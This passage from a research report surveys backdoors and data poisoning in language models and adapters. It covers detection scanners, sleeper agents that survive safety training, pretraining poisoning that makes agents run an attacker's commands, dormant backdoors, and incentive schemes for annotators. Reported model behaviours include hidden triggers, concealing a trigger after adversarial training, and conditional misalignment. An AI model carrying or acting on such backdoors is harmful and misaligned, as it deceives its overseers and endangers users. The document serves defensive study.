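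When Lelle removed all the similar phrases, the check missed four or five of the 30 backdoored adapters. The missed adapters all had relatively weak backdoors, much as in the TrojAI round on language models. A different trigger, a phrase claiming an administrator's permission, was harder to find. Without similar test phrases, the gap was no larger for two of the three adapters with this trigger than for a clean one. The average flagged two of the three and was borderline for the third.

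The false-positive rate of 0% is weak evidence because Lelle set the threshold just high enough that none of the four clean adapters would be flagged. The unchanged thresholds also caught all three backdoored adapters on a different base model, but that test had only one clean adapter. This model had also learned the trigger differently, responding to almost anything that started with the letters "per", including the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity".

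Lelle also tested a check on the weights, with results that conflict with those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Lelle found that the size of an adapter's changes separated clean from backdoored adapters almost perfectly, while the concentration of those changes in a few directions was close to useless. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was the least useful feature and that concentration worked much better. The studies used different tasks and examined different parts of the model, which may explain the difference. Nobody has found a sign in the weights that identifies all backdoored adapters.

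Lelle's weight check also failed to carry over to other settings. Its ROC-AUC fell from 1.0 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. A threshold that worked for one size of adapter flagged no adapters half that size and flagged every adapter twice that size, clean or not. A hub that used such a check would need a separate set of known clean adapters for every base model and adapter size.

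The check by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues may have another gap, because it examines only the attention parts of a layer. In an experiment on one adapter, Lelle found that the backdoor depended mainly on the MLP blocks, which process each token separately. If an adapter changed only those blocks, the check would have no changes to examine.

TokenScanner (Liu and Zhang, 2026) examines adapters for text-to-image models. It measures how strongly the adapter responds to every token in the vocabulary. Training on a trigger makes the adapter respond strongly to that token and a few related ones. For one part of the image model, TokenScanner divides the sum of the five highest responses by the sum of the 20 highest. The result is 0.25 if all 20 are equal and 0.77 if five are ten times as strong as the other 15. The scan takes between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds once the model has loaded.

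This test is the most realistic of the three, because its 840 clean adapters were popular ones from public platforms, but it also produced by far the highest false-positive rate. When Liu and Zhang trained clean adapters themselves, with the same settings as the backdoored ones, TokenScanner flagged none. Public adapters vary much more, and many have a legitimate activation word that produces a particular character or style. Liu and Zhang note that these words also cause strong responses, so they could account for some of the false alarms. If one adapter in 1,000 were backdoored, a false-positive rate of 10.95% would mean that fewer than one alarm in 100 was real. A stricter threshold cut the false-positive rate to 5.24%, but it also lowered the detection rate to 84.29%.

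TokenScanner does not need examples of backdoored adapters, so it has a better chance against new attacks than a classifier trained on known ones. However, Liu and Zhang chose some of its settings by comparing results on the same seven attacks, so those attacks were not entirely new to it. On two other image models, it caught all the backdoors except those with one password-like trigger, which raised the scores of more than 900 related tokens. Changing a setting from 5 to 1,000 restored detection to 100%, but a hub that didn't know the trigger would have had no obvious reason to change it.

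TokenScanner also helps a reviewer check its alarms, because the reviewer can try its top five suggested trigger words and look at the resulting pictures. For 99.4% of the backdoored adapters, those five included the real trigger or part of it. Neither of the other two checks produces a similarly short list drawn from the whole vocabulary.

### What hubs scan for today

None of these checks is a routine part of publishing a model. The established scans look for malware, or harmful code. Microsoft explains that an attacker can hide code in a model's files so that it runs as soon as somebody loads the model. Its Foundry platform offers malware scanning for prominent models. Such a scan checks the files as it would any other software and can stop an attack before anyone runs the model.

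A learned backdoor consists of ordinary-looking numbers in the model's weights, and the harmful behaviour appears only when the model processes a trigger. A malware scanner looks for malicious code and doesn't run the model on prompts, so a clean scan gives no information about what the model has learned.

This matters more now that language models work as agents that can run commands. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Pogorelec describes an example with Lazarus in which a change of date makes an agent download a harmful program during a routine task and run it with the agent's permissions. The program isn't in the model's files, so a malware scan of those files would not find it.

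Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every checkpoint with its stated base model, both before deployment and after each update. It also recommends limiting the damage from undetected backdoors by giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment with restricted internet access, and having them ask a person before taking high-impact actions.

Hubs have practical reasons for not testing learned behaviour more thoroughly. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note that hubs rarely have the original training data, and that running thousands of adapters on test prompts is slow. Haselhorst and colleagues' method requires training a separate model for each suspect. They would like an automatic version that runs whenever somebody uploads a model to a hub, but have not built one.

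### Repairing a model by further training

More training on good data may not remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues built backdoored language models and then put them through standard safety training. They tried training on good example answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly. As *The Trigger in the Haystack* recounts, the backdoors resisted all three. Haselhorst and colleagues add that adversarial training can teach a model to hide its trigger better.

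Ordinary training data rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to change the model's response to it. Adversarial training could help if testers find the real trigger, but if they find only similar prompts, the model may learn to give that response only to the exact trigger.

Hubinger and colleagues showed that these methods could fail, not that backdoors are impossible to detect or remove. Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues tried linear probes on similar models. A probe calculates a score from the model's internal activations $h$:

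$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

The numbers $w$ and $b$ come from training on contrasting examples. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, probes trained on generic pairs of examples could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. A developer could use such a probe to monitor a model in use and stop a harmful answer. The probe doesn't repair the model, and testing the model with it before release would reveal a backdoor only if a test prompt contained the trigger.

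If a scanner has reconstructed the trigger, the developer can at least train the model to give normal answers when the trigger is present. Since approximate versions of a trigger often work too, the training examples should include many variations of it. The developer still won't know whether the model has another backdoor with a different trigger.

### Repairing a model by pruning

Pruning is meant to remove the part of the network that produces the behaviour. *LLMBotomy* (Vörös, 2024) presents a related method that locates the neurons responsible for a backdoor and adds random noise to them, even when the backdoor isn't known in advance. Lazarus seems a good target for such methods because it uses fewer than ten neurons that ordinary prompts rarely activate. But rarely used neurons may also store rarely needed knowledge, so disabling all of them could remove some of the model's abilities.

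Lelle's experiment shows that a backdoor can depend on a small part of the network even when training has changed many weights. With the trigger present, the adapter produced the wrong answer "harmless" 73.3% of the time. When Lelle replaced the output of one type of MLP component in four consecutive layers with the output from a clean adapter, the rate fell to 3.3%. Replacing the output of one type of attention component never brought it below 46.7%.

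This was a way to locate the backdoor in one adapter, not a practical repair. Lelle already knew the trigger and had a clean adapter for the same task, and a user with a clean adapter could use that instead. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite evidence from Luong and Chen (2026) that the success of repairs that use adapters depends on the strength and direction of the changes. Adding an adapter trained on clean data may therefore fail if it doesn't change the model enough in the directions that the backdoor uses.

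A repair is also hard to verify. TrojAI's fidelity score compares the attack success rate before and after the repair, which is easy in an experiment where the researchers know the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure either rate. They can confirm that the repaired model still works on ordinary prompts, but not that the backdoor is gone. Merging often weakens backdoors, but the developer couldn't tell whether it had worked on their own model either. Going back to a version from before the suspected attack is often safer, if one exists and the developer has the resources to repeat the later training.

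### When checking last can work

Leaving the safety check until the model is finished makes sense if the harmful behaviour exists only in the whole model, a tester can trigger it, and somebody has the duty and the means to act on the result.

The whole model can behave in ways that no single contribution reveals. Individually harmless training examples can together teach a model dangerous knowledge, and each machine in a split training run holds only part of the model. In both cases, nobody can test the full behaviour until the parts are combined. But many harmful contributions are visible earlier. An odd trigger word in a dataset, for example, is easier to find before training than afterwards, and finding it early also lets the developer identify who supplied it.

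Eliciting the behaviour is the hardest condition to meet for backdoors. General faults such as low accuracy appear in ordinary tests. Testers can reconstruct fixed triggers with fixed responses, at least when the model has memorised them. They have much less information to work with when the trigger is a topic, a combination of conditions or the length of the input. Weight scanners don't need to elicit the behaviour, but so far they require either the original model or a large set of known examples that resemble the suspect model.

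A developer that trains a chatbot on crowdworkers' preferences is in the best position to act because it has all the weights, can delay the release and can return to an earlier version. The operator of an open-network run may be able to do the same if it holds every part of the model, as Pluralis Research does. In federated learning, the server has the final weights but often little clean data for testing them. Participants could test the model on their own data, but a hospital that found a fault would still need the server's operator to withdraw the model for everyone.

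Responsibility is least clear on a model hub. The volunteer who publishes an adapter may lack the skill to test it, or may be the attacker. The hub can remove a model but didn't make it, and it can't justify deleting a tenth of all clean adapters to remove a few bad ones. The user has the most direct interest in safety but is usually the least able to run a scan. Even if the hub deletes a backdoored model, people may already have merged it into other models, which stay online.

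## How an error missed at one point affects the others

Later training can change the effect of a bad contribution that gets past one check. After pretraining, developers usually train a chatbot to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then do preference training with DPO or with a reward model and PPO. An error may fade or persist through these stages. It may also lie dormant, so that tests don't detect it but a little more training brings it back. Some errors grow because other data strengthen them or because a developer trains new models on a faulty model's answers. An error can also damage a later check, for example when wrong labels end up in a test set.

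### Two studies of poisoned pretraining text

Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted comment text gets past data filters, and also trained models on such text. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights, and 0.1% of their pretraining text was planted to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave an answer favouring the first company a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text did so 52% to 55% of the time. The planted text raised this by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size.

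SFT on clean examples then removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model (7.4 of the original 18.6 points), compared with about 14% in the largest (2.6 of 19.0).

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the opposite trend. Its models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and 0.1% of their pretraining text was poisoned. They then went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on computer tasks, all with clean data. The finished models operated a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor made them run the attacker's command when the trigger was present. The table gives averages over three training runs for the more effective of two triggers.

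| Weights | At least one success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The figure for 32 tries is more relevant to an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one success. The single-try rate is closer to what one user would experience, and for the largest model it ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% between training runs. The gap between the two columns also shows that the backdoor worked more reliably on some prompts than on others. For the middle model, the single-try rate was 10.9%. If every prompt had that same chance of activating the backdoor, 32 tries would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. The actual figure was 51.9%, so many prompts must have had almost no chance of activating it.

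Later training did little to weaken this backdoor. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate over 32 tries was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end of training. Before SFT it averaged 30.2%, and in one run it was 1.3%, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. A developer who tested the pretrained model could have found almost nothing, and clean training would then have made the backdoor much more effective. Ordinary ability tests would not have revealed it either, since the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one scored 58.3%.

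The two studies planted different kinds of error. The poison about companies shifted a general preference without a trigger, and ordinary chat training may well disturb such a preference. The agents' backdoor relied on a trigger that clean data rarely contain. The tests also differed. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the same format as its poison, but used a chat format after SFT. Part of the drop may therefore come from the change of format and not from forgetting.

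The trends with size also conflict less than they seem to, because the size ranges barely overlap. In the study of comments, almost all of the decline happened below 709 million weights. From there to 1.3 billion, the remaining effect rose from 0.9 to 2.6 points. Without a margin of error, it is unclear whether that increase is real.

The models also differed in training as well as size. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight, so larger models received more text and more poison. The study of agents used the same 100 billion tokens for every model, which is about 167 tokens per weight for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed. Some of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from training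 length.

The poison itself mattered a great deal. With the same share of poisoned text and the same trigger, a second version of the poison reached only 3.2% over 32 tries in the largest model. With the other trigger, the stronger version reached 10.5%. A developer therefore can't tell from the share of poison and the size of the model alone whether later training will remove the damage.

Safety training meant to repair a model gives similarly mixed results. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one round of new safety training made some backdoors in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 nearly ineffective, while others kept a high success rate after several rounds. The best-known case is Anthropic's sleeper agents, whose backdoors persisted through three kinds of safety training.

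### Small doses of poison at two stages

Sanderson and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker can reach more than one stage. The attacker's backdoor was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. The study used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion.

The SFT dataset had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The reported poison shares for SFT are percentages of those 4,500, so a 2% share means 90 examples, or 0.37% of the whole dataset, and 0.5% means 22 or 23 examples, or 0.09%. After SFT with a 2% share, the backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered requests. Clean DPO or clean PPO then reduced the rate to near zero.

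A developer who ran only this test might decide not to worry about SFT data. The table shows the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model when the DPO data could be poisoned too.

| Poisoned share of SFT refusals | Poisoned share of DPO pairs | Attack success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

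Splitting the poison between the stages worked slightly better than putting all of it into DPO, although 1.5% in DPO alone was a serious attack. Comparing percentages understates the advantage because the datasets differ in size. In the preference data that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, 0.5% was 212 conversations. If Sanderson and colleagues used the same number of pairs, the attacker replaced about 212 poisoned pairs with 22 or 23 poisoned SFT examples and got a slightly stronger attack.

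With PPO, neither dose worked alone, but a 2% share in SFT and 5% in the reward model's data together produced a working backdoor in the larger models. The 1.7-billion model resisted even when the share in the reward data rose to 10%. (The paper is inconsistent here, since the caption of one chart of successful PPO attacks names this same model.)

The attack probably needed to poison both the supervised fine-tuning data and the reward model, because a reward model can reward only what the language model writes. After the poisoned fine-tuning, the language model already complies when the trigger appears, and the poisoned reward model then reinforces that behavior.

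Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. Their successful attacks don't quite show this, because they added the second round of poisoned data during preference training rather than after it. In another experiment, they put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned SFT and poisoned PPO stages, and the SFT backdoor did not return. A backdoor planted during DPO did survive into PPO, so an error was more likely to persist when no clean stage came between it and the next round of poisoned data.

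The attacks that combined well also used the same trigger at both stages. When the researchers gave each stage its own trigger, the two attacks did not strengthen each other. They scored Llama's answers to harmful requests with a clean reward model, which gives more harmful answers lower scores. The average was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Prompts with both triggers scored about the same as those with the DPO trigger alone. A developer therefore faces more risk from one attacker with access to both datasets than from two unrelated attackers, which is a reason to notice when the same company supplies both example answers and preference labels.

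### Backdoors that lie dormant

A direct test for a dormant backdoor is to retrain a repaired model on a few poisoned examples and see how fast the behaviour returns. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) ran this test on adapters repaired by subspace projection, which removes selected directions from an adapter's changes to the weights. The repair had lowered the attack success rate to 0%, but one pass over five poisoned examples raised it to 100%. One pass over the same examples had no effect on a model that never had the backdoor or on a harmless adapter.

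The repaired adapter had evidently kept most of what it had learned. During that first pass, its loss on the poisoned examples was 0.399, compared with 2.270 for the model without a backdoor, so it gave each token of the attacker's text a typical probability of about 67% instead of 10%. In a second test with Chinese text, the success rate after one pass was 100% for the repaired adapter and 25% for a fresh model.

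Further training on clean examples made the backdoor harder to bring back, and 500 examples worked better than 100. Two repairs can therefore both reduce attack success to 0% but differ greatly in how easily the backdoor can be brought back. TrojAI's fidelity measure compares attack success before and after a repair, so it would not distinguish them. The retraining test would, but only someone who already has examples of the backdoor can run it.

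If a repair leaves a dormant backdoor in the model, the source check has to be stricter afterwards. A filter that let five poisoned examples through might have been adequate before the repair, but now five can be enough to restore the attack if they carry the same trigger.

Faults can also become hidden without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common measures against broadly harmful behaviour can leave a model that still behaves this way in certain contexts, such as when a prompt resembles the original training data. The model learns this condition by accident. A tester who uses only ordinary prompts could therefore wrongly conclude that the measures had worked.

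### How clean data can strengthen poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to poisoned data can make the poison take effect. As in the experiments on subliminal learning, they had a teacher model continue lists of numbers, here for a user called Michael and with an instruction to answer only in German. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the same model had written for other users without the instruction. The new student answered 72% of general questions in German if they came from Michael, and none if they came from anyone else.

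Training just as long on the poisoned lists had no effect, so the extra training time did not cause this. Even 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced at most 4% German answers. When the total stayed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned, and was zero when all were clean or all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Let $T$ be 1 if the prompt asks for a list of numbers, and $M$ be 1 if it mentions Michael. The student learns how much each feature contributes to answering in German:

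$$\text{German} = a\,T + b\,M$$

Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so the data only establish that $a + b = 1$. Training on these examples tends to make $a$, the weight on the task, large and $b$, the weight on the name, small, so the model answers a general question from Michael in English. The clean lists contain the task without the name and have no connection with German. Adding them pushes $a$ towards 0, so $b$ has to rise towards 1, and the name becomes a trigger for German.

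The clean data had this effect when they closely resembled the poisoned data. Adding unrelated instructions weakened the effect. It also appeared in data other than number lists, though it was weaker for misbehaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on a task's grading, each paired with an instruction to cheat. With that instruction in the prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, about the same as before training. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%.

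A source check can miss a backdoor that forms only when data from different contributors is combined. A cautious developer might train a small trial model on a suspicious batch, find nothing wrong and accept the batch. Data from honest contributors doing the same task could then supply the contrast that turns the batch into a backdoor. A trial on the full mixture would be more informative, but the developer can't run it until all the contributions are in.

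### An error that grew from one model to the next

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an error that spread without any attack. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. The company traced the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. A reward meant to encourage the playful style had given higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

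The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the words also became more common without that personality, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's answers then became SFT data, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the increase came from the reused answers.

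OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. OpenAI therefore had to add an instruction to its coding product telling the model to avoid goblins and the other creatures. The filter had to catch raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which were part of the same habit, but keep most mentions of frogs, which were legitimate. Goblins are harmless and easy to notice, but a slight bias in medical advice could spread the same way and be much harder for users to spot.

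### When bad labels become the test

Checks on a finished model often compare its answers with labels from people. If a model influenced those labels, the comparison is partly circular. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations.

The annotators read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and marked the themes they found, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people judged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without help, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 3.1, as text or as highlighted answers, and could ignore them.

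The people labeling the excerpts usually followed GPT-4's suggestions. On the New York excerpts, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Mentions of one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19, which would have changed what a researcher concluded about people's reasons for getting vaccinated.

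The researchers then calculated the models' F1 scores, which penalise both missed and added themes, against both sets of labels.

| Model | F1 score against unassisted labels | F1 score against labels made with its own suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Only the reference labels differed between the two columns. The models' answers were the same, so the higher scores don't reflect any improvement in the models. The unassisted labels were imperfect too, since people often disagreed about the themes, and some suggestions may have corrected oversights. But a higher score doesn't show that they did, because the score would also rise if people had accepted GPT-4's mistakes.

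The usual source checks would have missed the problem. Annotators failed about 11.6% of the comprehension questions, with no significant difference between those with and without help. The suggestions did not save time, but the assisted groups felt more confident and agreed with one another more often. The choices shared by all five annotators matched GPT-4's labels 38% of the time with highlighted suggestions, compared with 8% without suggestions. A developer who judged label quality by agreement would have preferred the assisted labels.

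Using a different model as the reference would have only partly solved the problem. Llama's F1 score against GPT-4's labels was 0.62, so the two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with unassisted people. Schroeder and colleagues tested theme labelling, and the effect on preference labels may be larger or smaller. But crowdworkers who secretly consult a chatbot create the same kind of problem, and the developer doesn't know which labels to set aside. A test set labelled by people the developer has watched at work would at least protect the final measurement.

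### When a check throws out honest data

A check can also cause an error by rejecting a good contribution, and the damage can mislead people at the next check. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested robust aggregation methods on three medical datasets, each split across four to six hospitals or regions. One dataset had skin images from six centres, the largest of which held 53.4% of the training images. Even with no attacker, one of the methods, Krum, never used this centre's updates. Balanced accuracy, which counts every type of skin condition equally, was 23.2% with Krum and 49.6% with a plain average.

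The rules worked against different kinds of hospital in different datasets. In the heart-disease data, they gave too little influence to the smallest hospital, which had only 30 training patients. In the skin data, the median reduced the largest centre's influence to about half of an equal share. The median and similar rules generally penalised whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. This problem could reinforce itself, because a shared model that learns little from a hospital will probably keep fitting that hospital's patients badly, and the hospital's next updates may then look unusual again.

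Lost data can also look like damage from an attack. To separate the two, Malkani trained each model again without the attacking hospital. If $A$ stands for accuracy, then

$$A_{\text{attacked}} - A_{\text{normal}} = (A_{\text{without}} - A_{\text{normal}}) + (A_{\text{attacked}} - A_{\text{without}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing the hospital's honest data, and the second is the effect of the attack itself. The table shows both effects when the largest hospital attacks. The weighted median gives more weight to hospitals with more data.

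| Dataset and rule | Effect of losing honest data | Effect of the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, median | −19.1 points | +0.3 points |
| Skin images, median | −7.5 points | −3.8 points |
| Skin images, weighted median | −11.4 points | −25.1 points |

In the heart-disease test, accuracy fell by almost 19 points even though the median had blocked the attack. A developer who saw only the finished model's accuracy might conclude that the median had failed and switch to the weighted median, which raised accuracy on the skin images from 44.3% to 48.9% when nobody attacked. But the weighted median does so by letting the centre with more than half the data decide the result alone, which would give an attacker at that centre full control.

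In other cases, the mistake raises the finished model's test scores. *FineVision* (2025), which presents a collection of training data for models that handle images and text, cites evidence on a common filter that keeps only English captions. The filter made models worse at recognising things from other cultures and from under-represented social groups, but raised their scores on tests centred on Western countries. A developer who chose filters by those scores would keep this one. Dismissing workers with minority tastes can have a similar effect, because a reward model trained on the remaining workers' judgements will also give high scores to answers that suit the majority.

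### What derived models inherit

On a model hub, one missed error can spread to many models that the person who made it never sees. In the IBM family that Laufer and colleagues traced, all later generations came from two models. Testing those two would take far less work than testing every descendant, but it would only find faults already visible in them.

Some faults appear only in models derived from the original. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) describes work by Gloaguen and colleagues on backdoors that stay hidden in a base model and become active when a user trains it further on harmless data. The publisher could scan the base model and the user could inspect the new training data without either finding a problem, so someone would have to test the new model as well. A fault in the new model doesn't prove that someone tampered with the base, since fine-tuning on harmless data can also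 accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

Derived models can share ordinary weaknesses too. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) found that merged models with the same base could be vulnerable to the same manipulative text, even when every model in the merge had been through safety training. The weakness depended strongly on the base. Merging five models from one family may therefore not correct a fault in one of them, because all five may have it.

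How easily a user can remove an inherited fault depends partly on which file they downloaded. If they downloaded an adapter and the fault is in the base model, they can try the adapter with a repaired base once the publisher releases one, though it may work less well than before. A complete derived model already contains the faulty weights, so repairing the original does not fix it. If the fault is in the adapter, a repaired base may not help with either kind of file, and every model merged with that adapter needs its own test.

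## How pay and penalties change what contributors do

Contributors who know about a check may change how they work, especially if their pay depends on the result. A developer can use this to get better contributions, instead of only catching bad ones.

### When careless work doesn't pay

Suppose a worker gains an amount $G$ by cutting corners, a check catches this with probability $d$, and the penalty is $F$. Carelessness then loses money on average if

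$$d\,F > G$$

For a gain of $2 and a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $20. If the developer takes back the $2, that counts towards the $20. Raising the chance to 50% would lower the necessary penalty to $4.

Honest workers also get penalised when the check makes a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share $f$ of them, a worker who takes care avoids only part of the risk, and the condition becomes

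$$(d - f)\,F > G$$

With a false-positive rate of 2%, the penalty in the example rises from $20 to $25. An honest worker would then lose 50 cents per task on average, and the developer might have to pay more to keep good people.

A labelling company can withhold pay or close an account, but it can rarely fine a worker for a bad task, so the main penalty is usually the loss of future work. This matters a lot to someone with a steady, well-paid position, but hardly at all to someone who can come back after being removed, as some workers did at Scale AI.

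### People with outside motives

The condition works only if the penalty is large compared with everything the contributor could gain, including rewards from elsewhere. If a competitor offers a worker $1,000 to plant a backdoor and the chance of getting caught is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $10,000. Some people want to damage AI models even without being paid.

For example, Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to faulty training data in their pages so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the data contain code with logic errors and other bugs. On the campaign's website, the organisers call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they want to damage it. A member told The Register that others in the group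 work for major US AI companies.

AI companies don't pay these website owners for their pages, so they have no pay to withhold. They can filter the data, which makes the campaign less effective but doesn't remove the motive. Nobody has shown how many websites take part or whether the campaign has made any model worse.

Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) compares data poisoning to sabotage in labour disputes, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. People who see data poisoning as a protest may accept some risk of punishment. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group about data poisoning gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, though followers don't necessarily poison data themselves. AdNews also reports that misinformation groups got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of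 rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. A search summary can repeat a page it has just retrieved, so this doesn't show that the false posts affected any model's training.

### Golden questions

Most paid workers care about their pay, and a developer can base it on how they answer golden questions, which are tasks with a known answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets out two requirements for these questions.

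First, the answer must be certain. As with expert checks, when people split evenly on a pair, a worker's choice doesn't show how careful the worker was, so a bonus based on such pairs would depend on chance.

Second, golden questions must look like ordinary tasks and come from the same kind of material. Workers who can recognise them may answer them carefully and rush through the rest. A few dozen to about a hundred golden questions are safer than a handful, which workers could more easily learn to recognise.

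To find suitable questions, Liu, Cai and colleagues use an existing reward model. If it gives answer A a probability $\hat p$ of being preferred, its certainty is

$$2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

Certainty is 0 for an even split and 0.98 for a probability of 99%. The developer takes the pairs with the highest certainty, and experts can remove any doubtful ones. On most of the six preference datasets, the reward model agreed with the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by certainty.

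The researchers then hired 90 people on Prolific to pick the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Seven pairs were ordinary tasks with fairly clear answers, and two were golden questions. For 45 workers, the golden questions looked like the other tasks. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, as in a typical attention check. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both golden questions right.

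| Type of golden question | Accuracy on ordinary tasks, workers who passed | Accuracy on ordinary tasks, workers who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary task | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden golden questions separated good workers from weaker ones more clearly than the instruction did. This may be partly because they test the skill the developer wants, whereas the instruction only tests whether a worker noticed a sentence. In one pair, the instruction told workers to select the less safe answer, so a worker who judged the answers carefully but missed the sentence would have failed.

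With 45 people per group and seven ordinary tasks each, a four-point difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. Everyone was offered the same bonus, so the experiment also doesn't show that paying for golden questions makes people more careful. Since the best golden questions have obvious answers, a worker who copies from a good chatbot would probably pass them.

### Bonuses and proportional pay

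A developer can tie pay to the results of a check in two simple ways, by offering a fixed bonus to everyone who passes or by paying in proportion to the share of checked answers that pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who proposed showing workers the same pair twice, also calculated how well both kinds of contract work.

They compare each contract with an ideal case in which the company can see exactly how careful a worker is and pay for that. In reality, the company sees only $n$ checked answers, and luck affects the result. Most people dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to offer more on average to make up for the risk. The gap is how much worse off the company is than in the ideal case. For large $n$, and leaving out constant factors, it shrinks as

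$$\text{gap}_{\text{bonus}} \sim \frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n \ln n}} \qquad\qquad \text{gap}_{\text{proportional}} \sim \frac{1}{I\,n}$$

where $I$ measures how much one checked answer reveals about the worker's care. If a company goes from 100 checked answers to 400, the gap falls to a quarter of its size with proportional pay, but only to about 44% with a bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues proved that no other contract can close the gap at a faster rate than proportional pay.

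The bonus does worse because workers adjust to it. With more checks, luck matters less, so a worker can save effort by aiming closer to the pass mark and still expect the bonus, though some risk of narrowly missing it remains. Earlier work had found that bonuses approach the ideal exponentially fast, but it assumed that workers choose from a short list of effort levels. A worker who can instead be only slightly less careful is much harder to distinguish from a fully careful one.

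The value of $I$ depends on the check. If a worker takes care over a share $q$ of the pairs and a checked answer passes with probability $\frac{1 + cq}{2}$, then

$$I = \frac{c^2}{1 - c^2q^2}$$

For a worker with $q = 0.9$, $c$ is 0.98 and $I$ is about 4.3 on repeated pairs, given the small amount of indecision the paper assumes. For agreement with an expert on pairs that split people 70 to 30, $c$ is 0.4 and $I$ is about 0.18. With proportional pay, the company would need roughly 24 times as many expert checks as repeated pairs to reach the same gap.

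Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that proportional pay gives a company less control over how careful workers are than a bonus tied to a pass mark, which can hold them close to a chosen standard. A company that needs a minimum standard may therefore still prefer the bonus.

The pay results come from proofs and simulations, not from experiments that gave workers different contracts. They assume that a careless worker clicks at random, but paying workers for giving the same answer twice could encourage them to follow a simple rule instead, such as always choosing the longer answer. The model covers people who want to save effort, not attackers who want a particular answer to win.

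### Paying for informative agreement

Peer prediction is a way to pay workers when nobody knows the right answers. It rewards two workers for agreeing on the same question, but subtracts the agreement that would be expected even on different questions:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree on the same pair}) - P(\text{agree on two different pairs})$$

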